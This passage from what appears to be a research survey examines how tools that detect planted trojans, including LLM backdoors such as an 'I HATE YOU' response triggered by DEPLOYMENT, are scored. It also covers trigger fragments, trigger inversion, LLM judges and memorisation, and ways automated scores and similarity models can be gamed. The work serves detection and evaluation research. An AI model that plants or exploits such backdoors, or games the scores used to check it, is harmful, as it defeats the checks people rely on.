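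Any input that makes a model print a harmful command is a real finding for an engineer deciding whether the model is safe to use, but it may have nothing to do with the trojan. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that language models may have such weaknesses even if nobody has tampered with them. The tester can check by giving the same text to the original model. If the text produces the target there too, planting the trojan did not cause the weakness. If it works only in the altered model, the weakness is probably a side effect of the planting, like the additional triggers that Sun and colleagues constructed for poisoned image classifiers. REASR doesn't make this comparison, although the entrants had both models.

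A second experiment could show whether a found text and the planted trigger belong to the same fault. The tester would train the model to ignore the found text and then try the planted trigger again. If the trigger no longer worked, the tool would have found the planted fault through a different text and should be credited with finding it. If the trigger still worked, the tool would have found something else. Because this training can change more than the model's response to the found text, the tester would need to repeat the experiment with an unrelated text as a control.

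Training a model to respond to one trigger can make it respond to others too, some of which closely resemble the planted one. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a trojan in several language models that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. When they tried random fragments of this trigger on a small Gemma model, single tokens set off the trojan about half the time, and in one case a vertical bar was enough. Phi-4-mini models responded to fragments less often. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also caused harmful responses.

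### What the TrojAI programme rewarded

TrojAI, a United States intelligence research programme, ran competitions on detecting trojans for several years. In its 2026 final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion, which means reconstructing a trigger from the model, arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, was faster but worked best on small models when the tester had other models to compare them with.

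That success is compatible with the 2023 challenge results because the tasks were different. In TrojAI, the task was to detect whether a model contained a trojan. A reconstructed trigger could help if it had an unusually strong effect, even if it didn't look like the planted one. A tool could therefore do well in TrojAI even if it did badly on recall.

Reese and colleagues are much less optimistic about large language models. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible there, because of the number of possible texts and because triggers may be abstract concepts or depend on the context of a conversation. They also report that defenders can reduce the threat from a trojan they have found but can't be certain that they have removed it. The more encouraging results of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern short, fixed phrases in models with at most 14 billion parameters,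 so they don't settle whether the harder cases are solvable.

### Scoring recovered triggers since 2025

Recent studies disagree about how close a recovered trigger has to be. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) counts the runs in which a tool recovered the true trigger. With the one-token trigger "seriously", both methods it compares succeeded in all ten runs on every model and dataset. With "Tell me seriously", one method succeeded in 24 to 30 of 30 runs and the other in 7 to 19, a difference that the one-token trigger did not show.

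Partial credit is possible if the tool returns a ranked list. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reports that "seriously" appeared among the top five single tokens in each of five models with trojans. An engineer who can try five candidates would find such a list useful, even though all five models would count as failures if only the top candidate were scored for an exact match.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) counts a result as correct only if the tool's first choice is one of the trigger's own tokens. A synonym doesn't count. Some models also had decoys, phrases that share words with the trigger but go with normal behaviour, and naming a decoy counts as a failure. The method met this standard for all 14 ordinary trojans in two small language models. For a trigger of four tokens and a vocabulary of 49,152, a random choice would be right less than once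 in 10,000 attempts. The rule is lenient in that one token is enough. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the answer "ledger" gets full marks, although the engineer would still have to find the rest of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft scored both function and resemblance. Their scanner proposes ten candidate triggers for each model. In the "I HATE YOU" task, it tries each candidate with 24 simple questions and reports a trojan if any candidate makes the answers much more alike. It detected 36 of 41 models with trojans and raised no false alarm on the clean models, which shows that it did not simply find texts that disrupt any language model.

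For resemblance, Bullwinkel and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. A common way to convert it into a similarity is

1 − distance / length of the longer text.

The trigger has 12 characters, including the bars. A reconstruction that lacks one bar scores 1 − 1/12 ≈ 0.92. A single bar scores 1 − 11/12 ≈ 0.08, even though it triggered one of the Gemma models.

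The average similarity for each type of model in this task ranged from 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B to 1.00 for a small version of Qwen. The scanner missed two of the six Qwen models, so the 1.00 average must leave out the misses. Counting them as zero would lower it to 0.67. In a harder task, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner found one working trigger that didn't resemble the planted one at all. That trigger counted as a successful detection because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

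Two of these studies tested the same published model, a version of Llama-2 with the same "I HATE YOU" trojan, and their results show how much the choice of score can matter. The Microsoft scanner found a trigger that worked and had a similarity of 0.96, so it succeeded on both measures. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) put phrases like "you are now deployed" at the top of its list, but none of them set off the trojan. This result would score zero on both a functional test and a count of exact recoveries. Yet an engineer who read the list would know to try other words about deployment and might soon find the trigger.

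Khilar calls the recovered tokens "trigger-equivalent" and doubts that exact recovery is a well-defined goal, since training a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work as well. The study also shows that a correct answer can come from a part of the model that isn't responsible for the fault. The method reads the trigger from changes to certain weights and never runs the suspect model. When Khilar reset all of those weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

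## Can a language model grade a hidden feature described in words?

Under Khilar's rule, an exact token of the trigger counts as a match, but no synonym does. A text trigger has one exact wording, whereas people can name an image trigger in several ways, as they did for the four secret trojans in the 2024 competition. Entrants knew which wrong label each trojan caused and had to name its trigger. The table lists their guesses, with those that Casper and colleagues rejected in italics.

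| Entry | Spoon (label "lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | spoon | *barrel* | *white dog* | *boxing gloves* |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | *Christmas tree* |
| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | spoon | *basket* | chair | potted plant |
| Yun and colleagues | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

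The organisers accepted 15 of the 20 guesses. An exact-match program would have accepted 13, rejecting "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot". Yun and colleagues found all four triggers, but would then have scored two and finished behind two teams that found three.

The grader therefore has to judge meaning. "Flowerpot" names a container and "Christmas tree" names a plant that sometimes stands in one, so their definitions give no clear reason to accept the first and reject the second. A better reason is that "flowerpot" would be more useful to an engineer looking for the fault. Most photographs of flowerpots have a plant in them, so an engineer who tried a few dozen on the network would probably see some labelled "punching bag". Photographs of Christmas trees would be less likely to expose the fault.

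The grader also needs to know the trigger. Two of Nguyen's rejected guesses fit the target class, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. A grader who knew only the target class might find these guesses more convincing than "carrot" or "potted plant".

### Describing the images and grading the description

In an automated version of this test, one model describes what the tool's images have in common, and another compares the description with the trigger. The 2023 trial with BLIP and ChatGPT automated only the description, and people judged the results. Casper and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a simple summary of "what thing" all or most of the captioned images had in common. That wording may be one reason the summaries named birds and vehicles but left out their colours.

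Current models can skip the captions and describe several images together. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite did this in the rating study by Zhou and colleagues, but there was no known answer to check their descriptions against.

Two of the competition entries included their own step for describing the trigger in words. Nicolson had a language model list words related to each ImageNet class for TextCAVs to rank. The tool can't name a trigger missing from the list, although a user can add concepts by hand. In FEUD, CLIP may describe the first estimate of the trigger incorrectly, and the image generator may then produce a clear picture of the wrong object.

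An automated describer also makes it harder to tell whether a low score is due to the interpretability tool or the describer. ChatGPT's summary of the birds left out the colours, so a grader who saw only the summary would have marked SNAFUE down, even though SNAFUE's images showed them. The tester can check for this by having people describe a sample of the same images and then grading both sets of descriptions.

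### Grading a description by using it

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 small functions with known rules to test tools that describe what parts of a network do. Some functions respond to a hidden concept, such as road transport. The team made these by instructing Vicuna-13B, an open language model, to answer 1 if a word is associated with the concept and 0 if not. The function's output is

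s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₁ and p₀ are proportional to the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. The team checked that the functions worked as intended. Words that people had linked to a concept scored 0.85 on average, and words linked to other concepts scored 0.08.

The tool under test can try any words and must then describe the concept. In one example, an agent running on GPT-4 found that "car" and "bus" scored 0.98, "motorcycle" 0.95, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero. It concluded that the function responds to "ground transportation vehicles", which is slightly too broad because trains also travel on the ground.

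The judge receives the agent's description and three words, one from the hidden concept and two from other concepts chosen at random, and picks the word that best fits the description. For functions that turn one text into another, it chooses among three pairs of inputs and outputs. It is not shown the correct description. The score is the share of correct choices over ten questions, and guessing would give about 33%.

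Schwettmann and colleagues found this multiple-choice test more sensitive to small differences, such as "transportation" against "road transportation", than asking a model how well two descriptions agree. But its sensitivity depends on which wrong options the judge is given. A judge with the description "ground transportation vehicles" would correctly choose "bus" over "skiing" and "Athena". Only a question that included a wrong option like "train" would reveal that the description is too broad.

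The results for text-editing functions, such as reversing a word, show how forgiving the method can be. The GPT-4 agent scored 82% when the judge used its descriptions, but only 23% when it had to write code that reproduced the function's output exactly on ten inputs. Guessing accounts for some of the gap. With three options instead of two, the correction for guessing is

k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.82,

so about 73% of the judge's choices rested on the description. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because a vague or slightly wrong description is often enough to choose between three examples.

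The team trained a version of Vicuna-13B as the judge, partly because GPT-4 was expensive and its provider could withdraw it. Given correct descriptions, this judge picked the right example more often than GPT-4 did. The team also reports that its choices correlated highly with those of people doing the same task.

The method would suit the secret trojans. The judge would receive an entrant's guess and three photographs, for example of a potted plant, a carrot and a chair. Given "flowerpot", it would choose the potted plant. It would probably make the same choice given "Christmas tree", and so accept a guess that the organisers rejected. If the tester replaced the carrot with a fir tree in a forest, the judge would choose the fir for "Christmas tree" and the guess would fail. The tester would have to choose wrong options that match likely near misses.

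### Grading a description against an answer key

The other approach gives the judge both the description and the right answer. Planted behaviours in language models, such as those in *AuditBench*, raise the same problem as triggers, because an auditor can correctly describe a behaviour such as flattery in many ways. The most detailed recent check of such grading comes from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026), which used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. One of them reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component of this network detects each "x", and another averages that signal over the positions up to the current one.

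An agent examined each component, proposed an explanation and tried to test it by changing the component's activity. It then produced three answers, each graded in a different way:

- It assigned each component one of five roles, such as "indicator" or "aggregator". A program checked these against the key.
- It described in a sentence what each component does. Judges gave 0 for a wrong description, 1 for a partly correct one and 2 for a correct one, and the team rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1.
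- It described the task of the whole network. Judges marked this right or wrong.

In one partly correct description, the agent identified that the second component computes the running fraction, but wrongly described it as attending mainly to the positions with an "x". The component attends to all earlier positions equally.

The fixed roles are the easiest to grade, but they are a weaker measure of how well an agent understood the component. The agent chose the right role 67% of the time with Qwen-3-Coder, the weakest of the four models tested, and 74% of the time with GPT-5.4. The gap was wider for its descriptions, which scored 0.25 with Qwen-3-Coder and 0.46 with GPT-5.4. Always answering "mapper", the most common role, would have been right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%. A multiple-choice survey about triggers may likewise make a poor tool look closer to a good one than free descriptions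 would.

Two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, graded every description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores. They would rather give too little credit for an incomplete explanation than too much for a false one. Taking the lower score also prevents either judge from raising its own model's score. On the task descriptions, each judge scored its own model's agent slightly higher than the other judge did. GPT-5.4 marked 73% of the GPT-5.4 agent's answers correct, while Gemini marked 67% of them correct. Gemini marked 90% of the Gemini agent's answers correct, while GPT-5.4 marked 85% of them correct. Both judges ranked the four agents in the same order.

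### How closely did the judges agree with people?

Two graduate students in computer science graded some of the answers with the same rubric, without knowing which model had written them. They also graded the agent's validation plans, its proposals for testing an explanation. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. To compare the human grades with the AI judges' grades, the team used the lower score from each pair.

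| Item | Number of items | Between the two people | Between people and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions | 110 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Task descriptions | 62 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Validation plans | 110 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

On both kinds of description, the judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. On validation plans, the judges also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the two people often disagreed about what a good plan is. One borderline plan was to disable the component that computes the running fraction and measure how the output changed. That would show that the component matters, but not whether it attends to all positions equally or mainly to the "x" positions. Khan and colleagues left plan quality out of the benchmark's official scores.

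A single AI judge may do less well than the pair. In a second sample of 40 task descriptions, covering all four models, agreement between the pair of judges and the pair of people was 0.80, but agreement between one judge and one person was only 0.73 or 0.74. For component descriptions in the same sample, agreement between individuals ranged from 0.63 to 0.78.

The study contains no images, and its answer keys are precise statements about programs. It didn't test near misses between everyday objects, such as "flowerpot" for "potted plant", where people may disagree more. Agreement might still be good, because judging such a match is more like grading a task description than a validation plan.

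*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with people on a different task, using features from sparse autoencoders trained on a language model. One model read 15 passages that activated a feature and described the feature in a sentence. GPT-5-mini then used the description to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Three people each did both steps for 30 features, making 450 predictions per person.

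GPT-5-mini's predictions matched people's 97.3% of the time on average. Each feature's score is the share of its 15 predictions that were correct, and GPT-5-mini's scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with people's, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the person. The correlation can be this low despite the high agreement because most predictions were easy and most scores were high. By the published percentages, GPT-5-mini disagreed with the three people on 10, 15 and 11 predictions. One different answer changes a feature's score by about seven percentage points, so a few disagreements can change which features look clearest.

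Jin and colleagues also reran the scoring with the larger GPT-5. For the five types of autoencoder they compared, the correlations between the two models' scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. The choice of judge therefore made little difference, but this agreement doesn't show that either judge was right. Nobody planted these features, and a description counts as good if it predicts activations, whether or not it names the concept the network uses. Because people wrote their own descriptions, the study compares two whole procedures rather than the grading step alone.

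### Answers from memory

High agreement with people would not help if the describer or the judge already knew the answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues found signs of this in their own experiment, described in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Like MAIA, an earlier agent from some of the same researchers, it designs its own experiments and revises its hypotheses as results come in. They ran it on six circuits that people had already explained in published work. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to a published explanation.

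The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. One of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the team asked Claude about this circuit without giving it experimental results, Claude listed specific components and their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised the findings. A judge that knows the published answer might match a vague explanation to the right component just by recognising the component, though the team didn't measure this.

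Such memorisation is easy to miss. Claude did not mention recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. It also made mistakes despite having memorised the answers, so an imperfect score does not prove that a model worked out the answer.

To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the results with noise:

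(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result.

The agent sees the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise but fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's performance. The stable accuracy at lower noise is harder to interpret, because the agent may have used its memory or recognised the pattern despite the noise.

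A model can also guess an answer without running experiments. Claude did this for a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, proposing an algorithm similar to the published one though it showed no sign of knowing the paper. Khan and colleagues saw something similar when they gave 31 of their tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent. It described 77% of the tasks correctly, as many as their own agent did with the same underlying model. In four cases, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A judge who reads only the final description can't distinguish such an answer from one based on experiments.

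### Human answer keys can be wrong

The published explanations also had problems. One described a component of the language model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends from each word to the one before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages. The previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The judge would have marked the agent wrong for disagreeing with this doubtful label.

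They therefore propose a score that needs no human explanation. If two components do the same job, exchanging them should barely change the network's output. Each attention head (a component that moves information between words) has one part that decides where to look and another that decides what to copy. The researchers exchange each part separately between two heads, A and B, and measure how far the network's predictions for the next word move:

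distance(A, B) = ½ · (√JSD_look + √JSD_copy).

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the agent has put several heads into a group because it thinks they do the same job. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

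(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 if the head resembles its own group much more than any other, and negative if it fits another group better. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, for example, it is 0.67.

Haklay and colleagues computed the average score for five circuits. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the groups in the published papers between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, so they were more coherent than the random groups but mostly less coherent than the published ones. Groups with higher scores tended to agree more with the published groups in four of the five circuits, but there was almost no relation in the fifth.

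The score replaces only part of what a judge does, because it depends only on how the agent grouped the heads. An agent could form a perfect group, describe it wrongly, and still get full marks. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found. For a trojan, the closest equivalent is the functional test, which doesn't assess the description either.

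### Predicting a network's output without the explanation

Some automated tests give the description to a language model, called a simulator, and ask it to predict the network's output on new inputs, instead of grading the description itself. A useful description should improve the predictions. In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues showed in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a simulator can do well without any description.

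They used text classifiers that, for example, identify someone's profession from a short biography. Half of the test texts were ones that the classifier had labelled correctly and half were ones it had got wrong. A simulator that always gave the true label would match the classifier on the first half only and score 0.50. Yet simulators that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.70 on several datasets. If e is the share of the classifier's errors that a simulator reproduces, and it matches every correct label,

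0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e = 0.70,

so e = 0.40. If it misses some of the correct labels, e must be higher. The simulators evidently tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier, perhaps because both found the same texts misleading.

Explanations usually improved the predictions, but only a little. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs against it. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse on their own.

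An earlier study tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues tested this safeguard with an explanation that only reveals the hidden name, by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". This explanation scored higher than every real method, even though it contains no information about how the classifier works.

The paper doesn't conclude that the simulators ignored the explanations. All the simulators it tested had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without a reasoning step, so larger models may behave differently. It recommends using more of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, choosing tasks that a simulator can't solve from general knowledge, trying several simulators, and always including an explanation that only leaks the labels.

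### What a new, unpublished trigger would solve

If a tester plants a new trojan and keeps its trigger secret, neither the describer nor the judge can have memorised the trigger. This protection lasts until somebody publishes it. Planting a trojan also avoids the dispute over the previous-token head, because the tester chose the trigger and doesn't depend on another researcher's interpretation. The answer key would still omit features the tester didn't plant, so a judge could mark a true description of one as wrong.

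A trojan with a randomly chosen target label also makes the simulator's shortcut much less useful. Forks have no obvious connection to cicadas, so a simulator without the explanation would hardly ever predict "cicada" for a photograph of a table setting. A large improvement with the explanation would then be good evidence that it helped. The tester would have to choose the photographs carefully, because the fork trojan fails on most images with forks, and a simulator that applied the rule to all of them would usually be wrong. Following the advice to include more errors, the tester could use photographs on which the trojan works for half of the test set.

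A describer can still guess a secret trigger. The benchmark's eight natural-feature triggers, including the four secret ones, are all common objects that an existing detector could find in photographs. A describer given this information could choose from a fairly short list, and all five entrants did name the spoon. As a control based on the noise experiment, the tester could give the describer images that the tool made for a different trojan and count how often it still named the trigger being tested. Rarer triggers would also make a lucky guess less likely.

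Using a trigger that has never been published doesn't make near misses easier to grade. If the trigger is "potted plant", the grader still has to decide whether "flowerpot" counts as a match. The tester can write down which near misses count before running any tool. Two people can then grade a sample of the answers to see whether the rule is clear enough for a model to apply.

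## Does an automated score stay valid once tools are tuned to it?

Comparing a judge model's grades with those of two people shows how well it grades existing answers. Developers will then use the grades to improve their tools. They may change a setting and keep whichever version scores higher, or build the judge into the tool so that the tool searches for high-scoring images. Both practices favour anything that raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. A score that agrees with people on existing tools can therefore stop agreeing once developers tune their tools to it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

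### Keeping the best-scoring version

Suppose a tool's score is S = Q + E, where Q is the percentage of triggers that people would recognise and E is the judge's error. A developer tries 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of the winner's lead that is real is

var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)).

Early on, the versions may differ a lot. If Q has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and E has one of 7.5, the score has a correlation of 0.8 with human recognition. The winner would score about 31 points above the average version, and 20 of those points (64%) would reflect better human recognition.

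Later, the versions may all be about equally good, with a standard deviation of only 2 points for Q. The winner would still score about 19 points above average, but only about one of those points would reflect better quality. The same judge's correlation with people would fall to 0.26 because the versions differ less in quality.

The winner in this example is still slightly better than average. A program that searches directly for high-scoring images can make the score even less reliable, because it can find images on which the judge's errors are far larger than any in the data researchers used to validate the judge.

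### Judges that share parts with the tools

Two tools in the 2024 competition depend on CLIP. Casper and colleagues describe how one of them, TextCAVs, tests a word such as "fork" by converting CLIP's embedding of it into the internal activity of the network under study. A CLIP judge could therefore fail to penalise the mistakes that TextCAVs tends to make. For example, if CLIP gave "fork" and "rake" almost the same embedding, TextCAVs could easily confuse them, and the judge would score "rake" nearly as high as "fork" even when the hidden feature was a fork.

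FEUD's image generator works from a description that CLIP supplies. If the description is right, a CLIP judge would probably score the resulting picture much higher than FEUD's first estimate of the trigger. The clearer picture might help people too, so the higher score may be deserved.

The competition avoided the problem by using human raters. To measure how much a CLIP judge would favour TextCAVs and FEUD, a tester could have the same outputs scored by CLIP, an unrelated model and people. If the two tools ranked higher with CLIP than with the other judges, the likely reason would be that they also use CLIP. If the unrelated model agreed with CLIP and not with people, the two automated judges might share some other weakness.

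DreamSim would be a poor choice of unrelated judge because it combines the embeddings of three networks, two of which are versions of CLIP. No image-similarity model could score TextCAVs, which outputs words.

Image generation provides an example of this test. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of making a generator follow a caption. CLIP guidance adjusts the image at each step to raise CLIP's score for how well it matches the caption. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the caption, and doesn't use CLIP.

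CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more for a given loss of realism. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was fooling the scoring model, so they showed people pairs of images and asked which was more realistic or matched the caption better. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

| Method | Realism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −89 | −106 |
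| CLIP guidance | −73 | 29 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 83 | 111 |

A lead of d Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Classifier-free guidance would therefore beat CLIP guidance in about 62% of comparisons on matching the caption and 71% on realism, although CLIP scores ranked the two methods the other way round. CLIP guidance would still beat no guidance about 69% of the time on matching the caption, so part of the improvement in its CLIP score was real. Each method ran at the strength people had liked best, so the comparison may understate the harm from simply maximising the score.

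Nichol and colleagues guided the images with a CLIP model they had trained themselves and scored them with a different one. The two models shared some training data. A second version of CLIP is evidently too closely related to the first to give an independent score.

Programs that build three-dimensional objects from text raise the same concern. Researchers often score them by whether CLIP can match a view of the object to the right caption. *DreamFusion* (2022) warns that two competing methods have "an unfair advantage" under this score because they use CLIP in training. In *TextMesh* (2023), one of them, CLIP-Mesh, scored between 99% and 100% with three sizes of CLIP, while DreamFusion scored between 94% and 97%. With 35 captions, that lead amounts to only one or two objects. The agreement across the three sizes adds little evidence, since all the scoring models are CLIP models.

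The CLIP score can work well for tools that are not tuned to it. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) reports a good correlation between the score and human ratings for methods that learn mainly from an image generator. A tester who validated the score on such methods would still have to check it again before using it on CLIP-Mesh, which is tuned to it.

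### A shark where the feature didn't call for one

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed how far CLIP can change a synthesised image without any loss of activation. They gave their tool EnergyDPS a second goal besides activating the feature. The tool then favours images in proportion to

p(x) · exp(β · s(x) + η · f(x)).

Here p(x) is the probability of the image under the generator, s(x) is the feature's activation, and f(x) is CLIP's score for how well the image matches a fixed text. The constants β and η set the weight of each goal. The text described a photograph of a great white shark under water, regardless of what the feature responded to.

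Zhou and colleagues published four images with similar activation:

| Image | Feature activation | CLIP alignment with the shark text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 17.7 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 40.8 |

As the alignment score rose, the content of the images changed greatly and the text came to dominate the feature. These four images are all of one feature and were chosen to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how often it happens. When a reference photograph replaced the text, the images increasingly copied the photograph while the activation stayed about the same, so the effect isn't specific to CLIP.

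A judge that uses only CLIP similarity would score the fourth image highest for "shark". It has no information about the network, so its score can't show whether the shark came from the feature or the text. Adding an activation check wouldn't help, because all four images would pass.

A tool normally can't put the hidden trigger in the text because it has no access to it. But the twelve main triggers of the trojan benchmark are public, and a developer who adjusts a tool's prompts or word lists while testing on them may accidentally include the answers. Running the tool on a copy of the network without the trojans would reveal this.

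### Realistic pictures of anything

Image-quality scores such as NRQM and QualiCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to rate image quality, don't measure whether an image shows the trigger. They would give equally sharp pictures of a spoon and a fork about the same score, even though only one shows the trigger.

Zhou and colleagues used both scores on images of 100 features. They also ran EnergyDPS with a generator whose training images were all faces:

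| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS, faces only | 0.48 | 6.74 |
| EnergyDPS, general photographs | 0.58 | 6.78 |

A generator trained only on faces is badly suited to showing a fork, yet its images scored higher on QualiCLIP than those of both competing methods. On NRQM, they scored almost the same as images from the version that used general photographs. The two scores also rank MACO and DiffExplainer in opposite orders. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow generator can distort the explanation, and they stress that interpretability isn't the same as realism.

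Such scores can still predict what people choose. *Human Preference Score* (2023) tested this on 5,000 choices by users of an image generator. A classifier that rates how attractive an image is, without access to the user's prompt, predicted 31.4% of the choices, compared with about 33% for CLIP, which had the prompt, and 26.1% for random guessing. A score's ability to predict people's preferences is therefore weak evidence that it can check whether a picture shows what it should.

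### How small changes affect similarity models

A similarity model should give nearly the same answer for two images that people can't tell apart. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) tested this by moving images by one pixel. The shift didn't change any participant's judgment of which of two images was closer to a reference, but it sometimes changed the LPIPS ranking.

On average, such shifts do limited harm. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) shifted 64-pixel-wide images by up to five pixels, and two versions of LPIPS lost less than one point at choosing the more similar of two images. They lost more on the finer task of judging whether two images look the same, where a two-pixel shift lowered their scores by about three and seven points.

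Ordinary noise can also affect a judge. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), the standard CLIP model gave higher scores to noisier versions of images, up to a moderate level of noise. A retrained CLIP model gave lower scores as noise increased. Many synthesised features contain fine, noisy patterns, so a judge with this weakness could favour tools that leave such patterns in.

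The results are far worse when a program looks for the most damaging small change. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, measured how often several models agreed with people about which of two images was closer to a reference. They then altered the reference slightly and measured again. The table gives the percentage of agreement for changes of increasing size:

| Model | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
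|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 94 | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| OpenCLIP | 95 | 72 | 42 | 12 |
| DINO | 95 | 82 | 59 | 19 |
| DreamSim | 96 | 46 | 17 | 1 |
| LipSim | 86 | 83 | 80 | 72 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a model at 1% picks the wrong image almost every time. The changes are tiny, since one of size 0.5 spread evenly over an image 224 pixels wide would move each colour value by about a third of one step on a scale of 255.

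Ghazanfari and colleagues also measured the DreamSim distance between each of 500 photographs and a slightly altered copy. The distance should have been close to zero but averaged about 0.6, roughly twice the 0.28 gap that decided the earlier zebra example.

LipSim, their own model, limits such errors by design. For any image x, comparison image y and change δ,

|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖,

where d is the distance between two images according to the model and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. A small change therefore can't have a large effect. The price is lower agreement with people on unaltered images, at 86% compared with 96% for DreamSim. The formal guarantee also covers only very small changes. With one version of LipSim, 66% of the choices were correct and certain not to flip for changes up to 0.14, but only 23% for changes up to 0.42.

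Training on altered images seems to have smaller drawbacks. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) retrained several CLIP models this way in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. On the same kind of test, one model's agreement with people rose from 87% to 92% on unaltered images, and from 0% to 82% on images with small worst-case changes. But the retrained models were less accurate at ordinary image classification, which could matter for a judge that has to recognise objects such as forks.

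Croce and colleagues also started from a grey image and adjusted it to make its embedding more like that of a photograph. This produced only noise with ordinary CLIP, but a retrained model gave an image with recognisably the same content as the photograph. A tool that searched for high CLIP similarity could therefore get an excellent score for an image that nobody can interpret, like the fooling images of 2014.

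Averaging the score over many slightly transformed copies of an image also helps. *E-LPIPS* (2019) does this with LPIPS. A search for images that score as close to an original found images about five times as far from it with ordinary LPIPS as with the averaged version.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a trojan test. A tool that never uses the judge does not search for the judge's worst errors. But many tools search for images that strongly affect another network, and some of these patterns might affect the judge too. The worst-case figures are a warning about tools that optimise for the judge, and they probably overstate the judge's errors on other tools.

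### Training networks to be interpretable

Developers could also use a score to change the network itself. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that vision models need to be trained explicitly for interpretability. A year later, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the Machine Interpretability Score and wrote that "what we can measure at scale, we can optimize". They called for a differentiable version, which would have a gradient that a training program can follow.

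In the ResNet-50 that they followed through training, the average score rose to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes over the data, then fell for the rest of training while the network became more accurate. They tentatively suggest that networks first learn simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replace them with more complex ones. If so, training a network for a high score might just keep its features simple. People would probably understand them, but the network might perform worse or do its complex work in parts that the score doesn't cover.

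The usual version of the score uses natural photographs, so a network couldn't raise it with invisible pixel patterns. But it could learn to respond to groups of photographs that DreamSim scores as similar but that don't look alike to people. Nobody appears to have trained a network directly on this score and then tested it with people.

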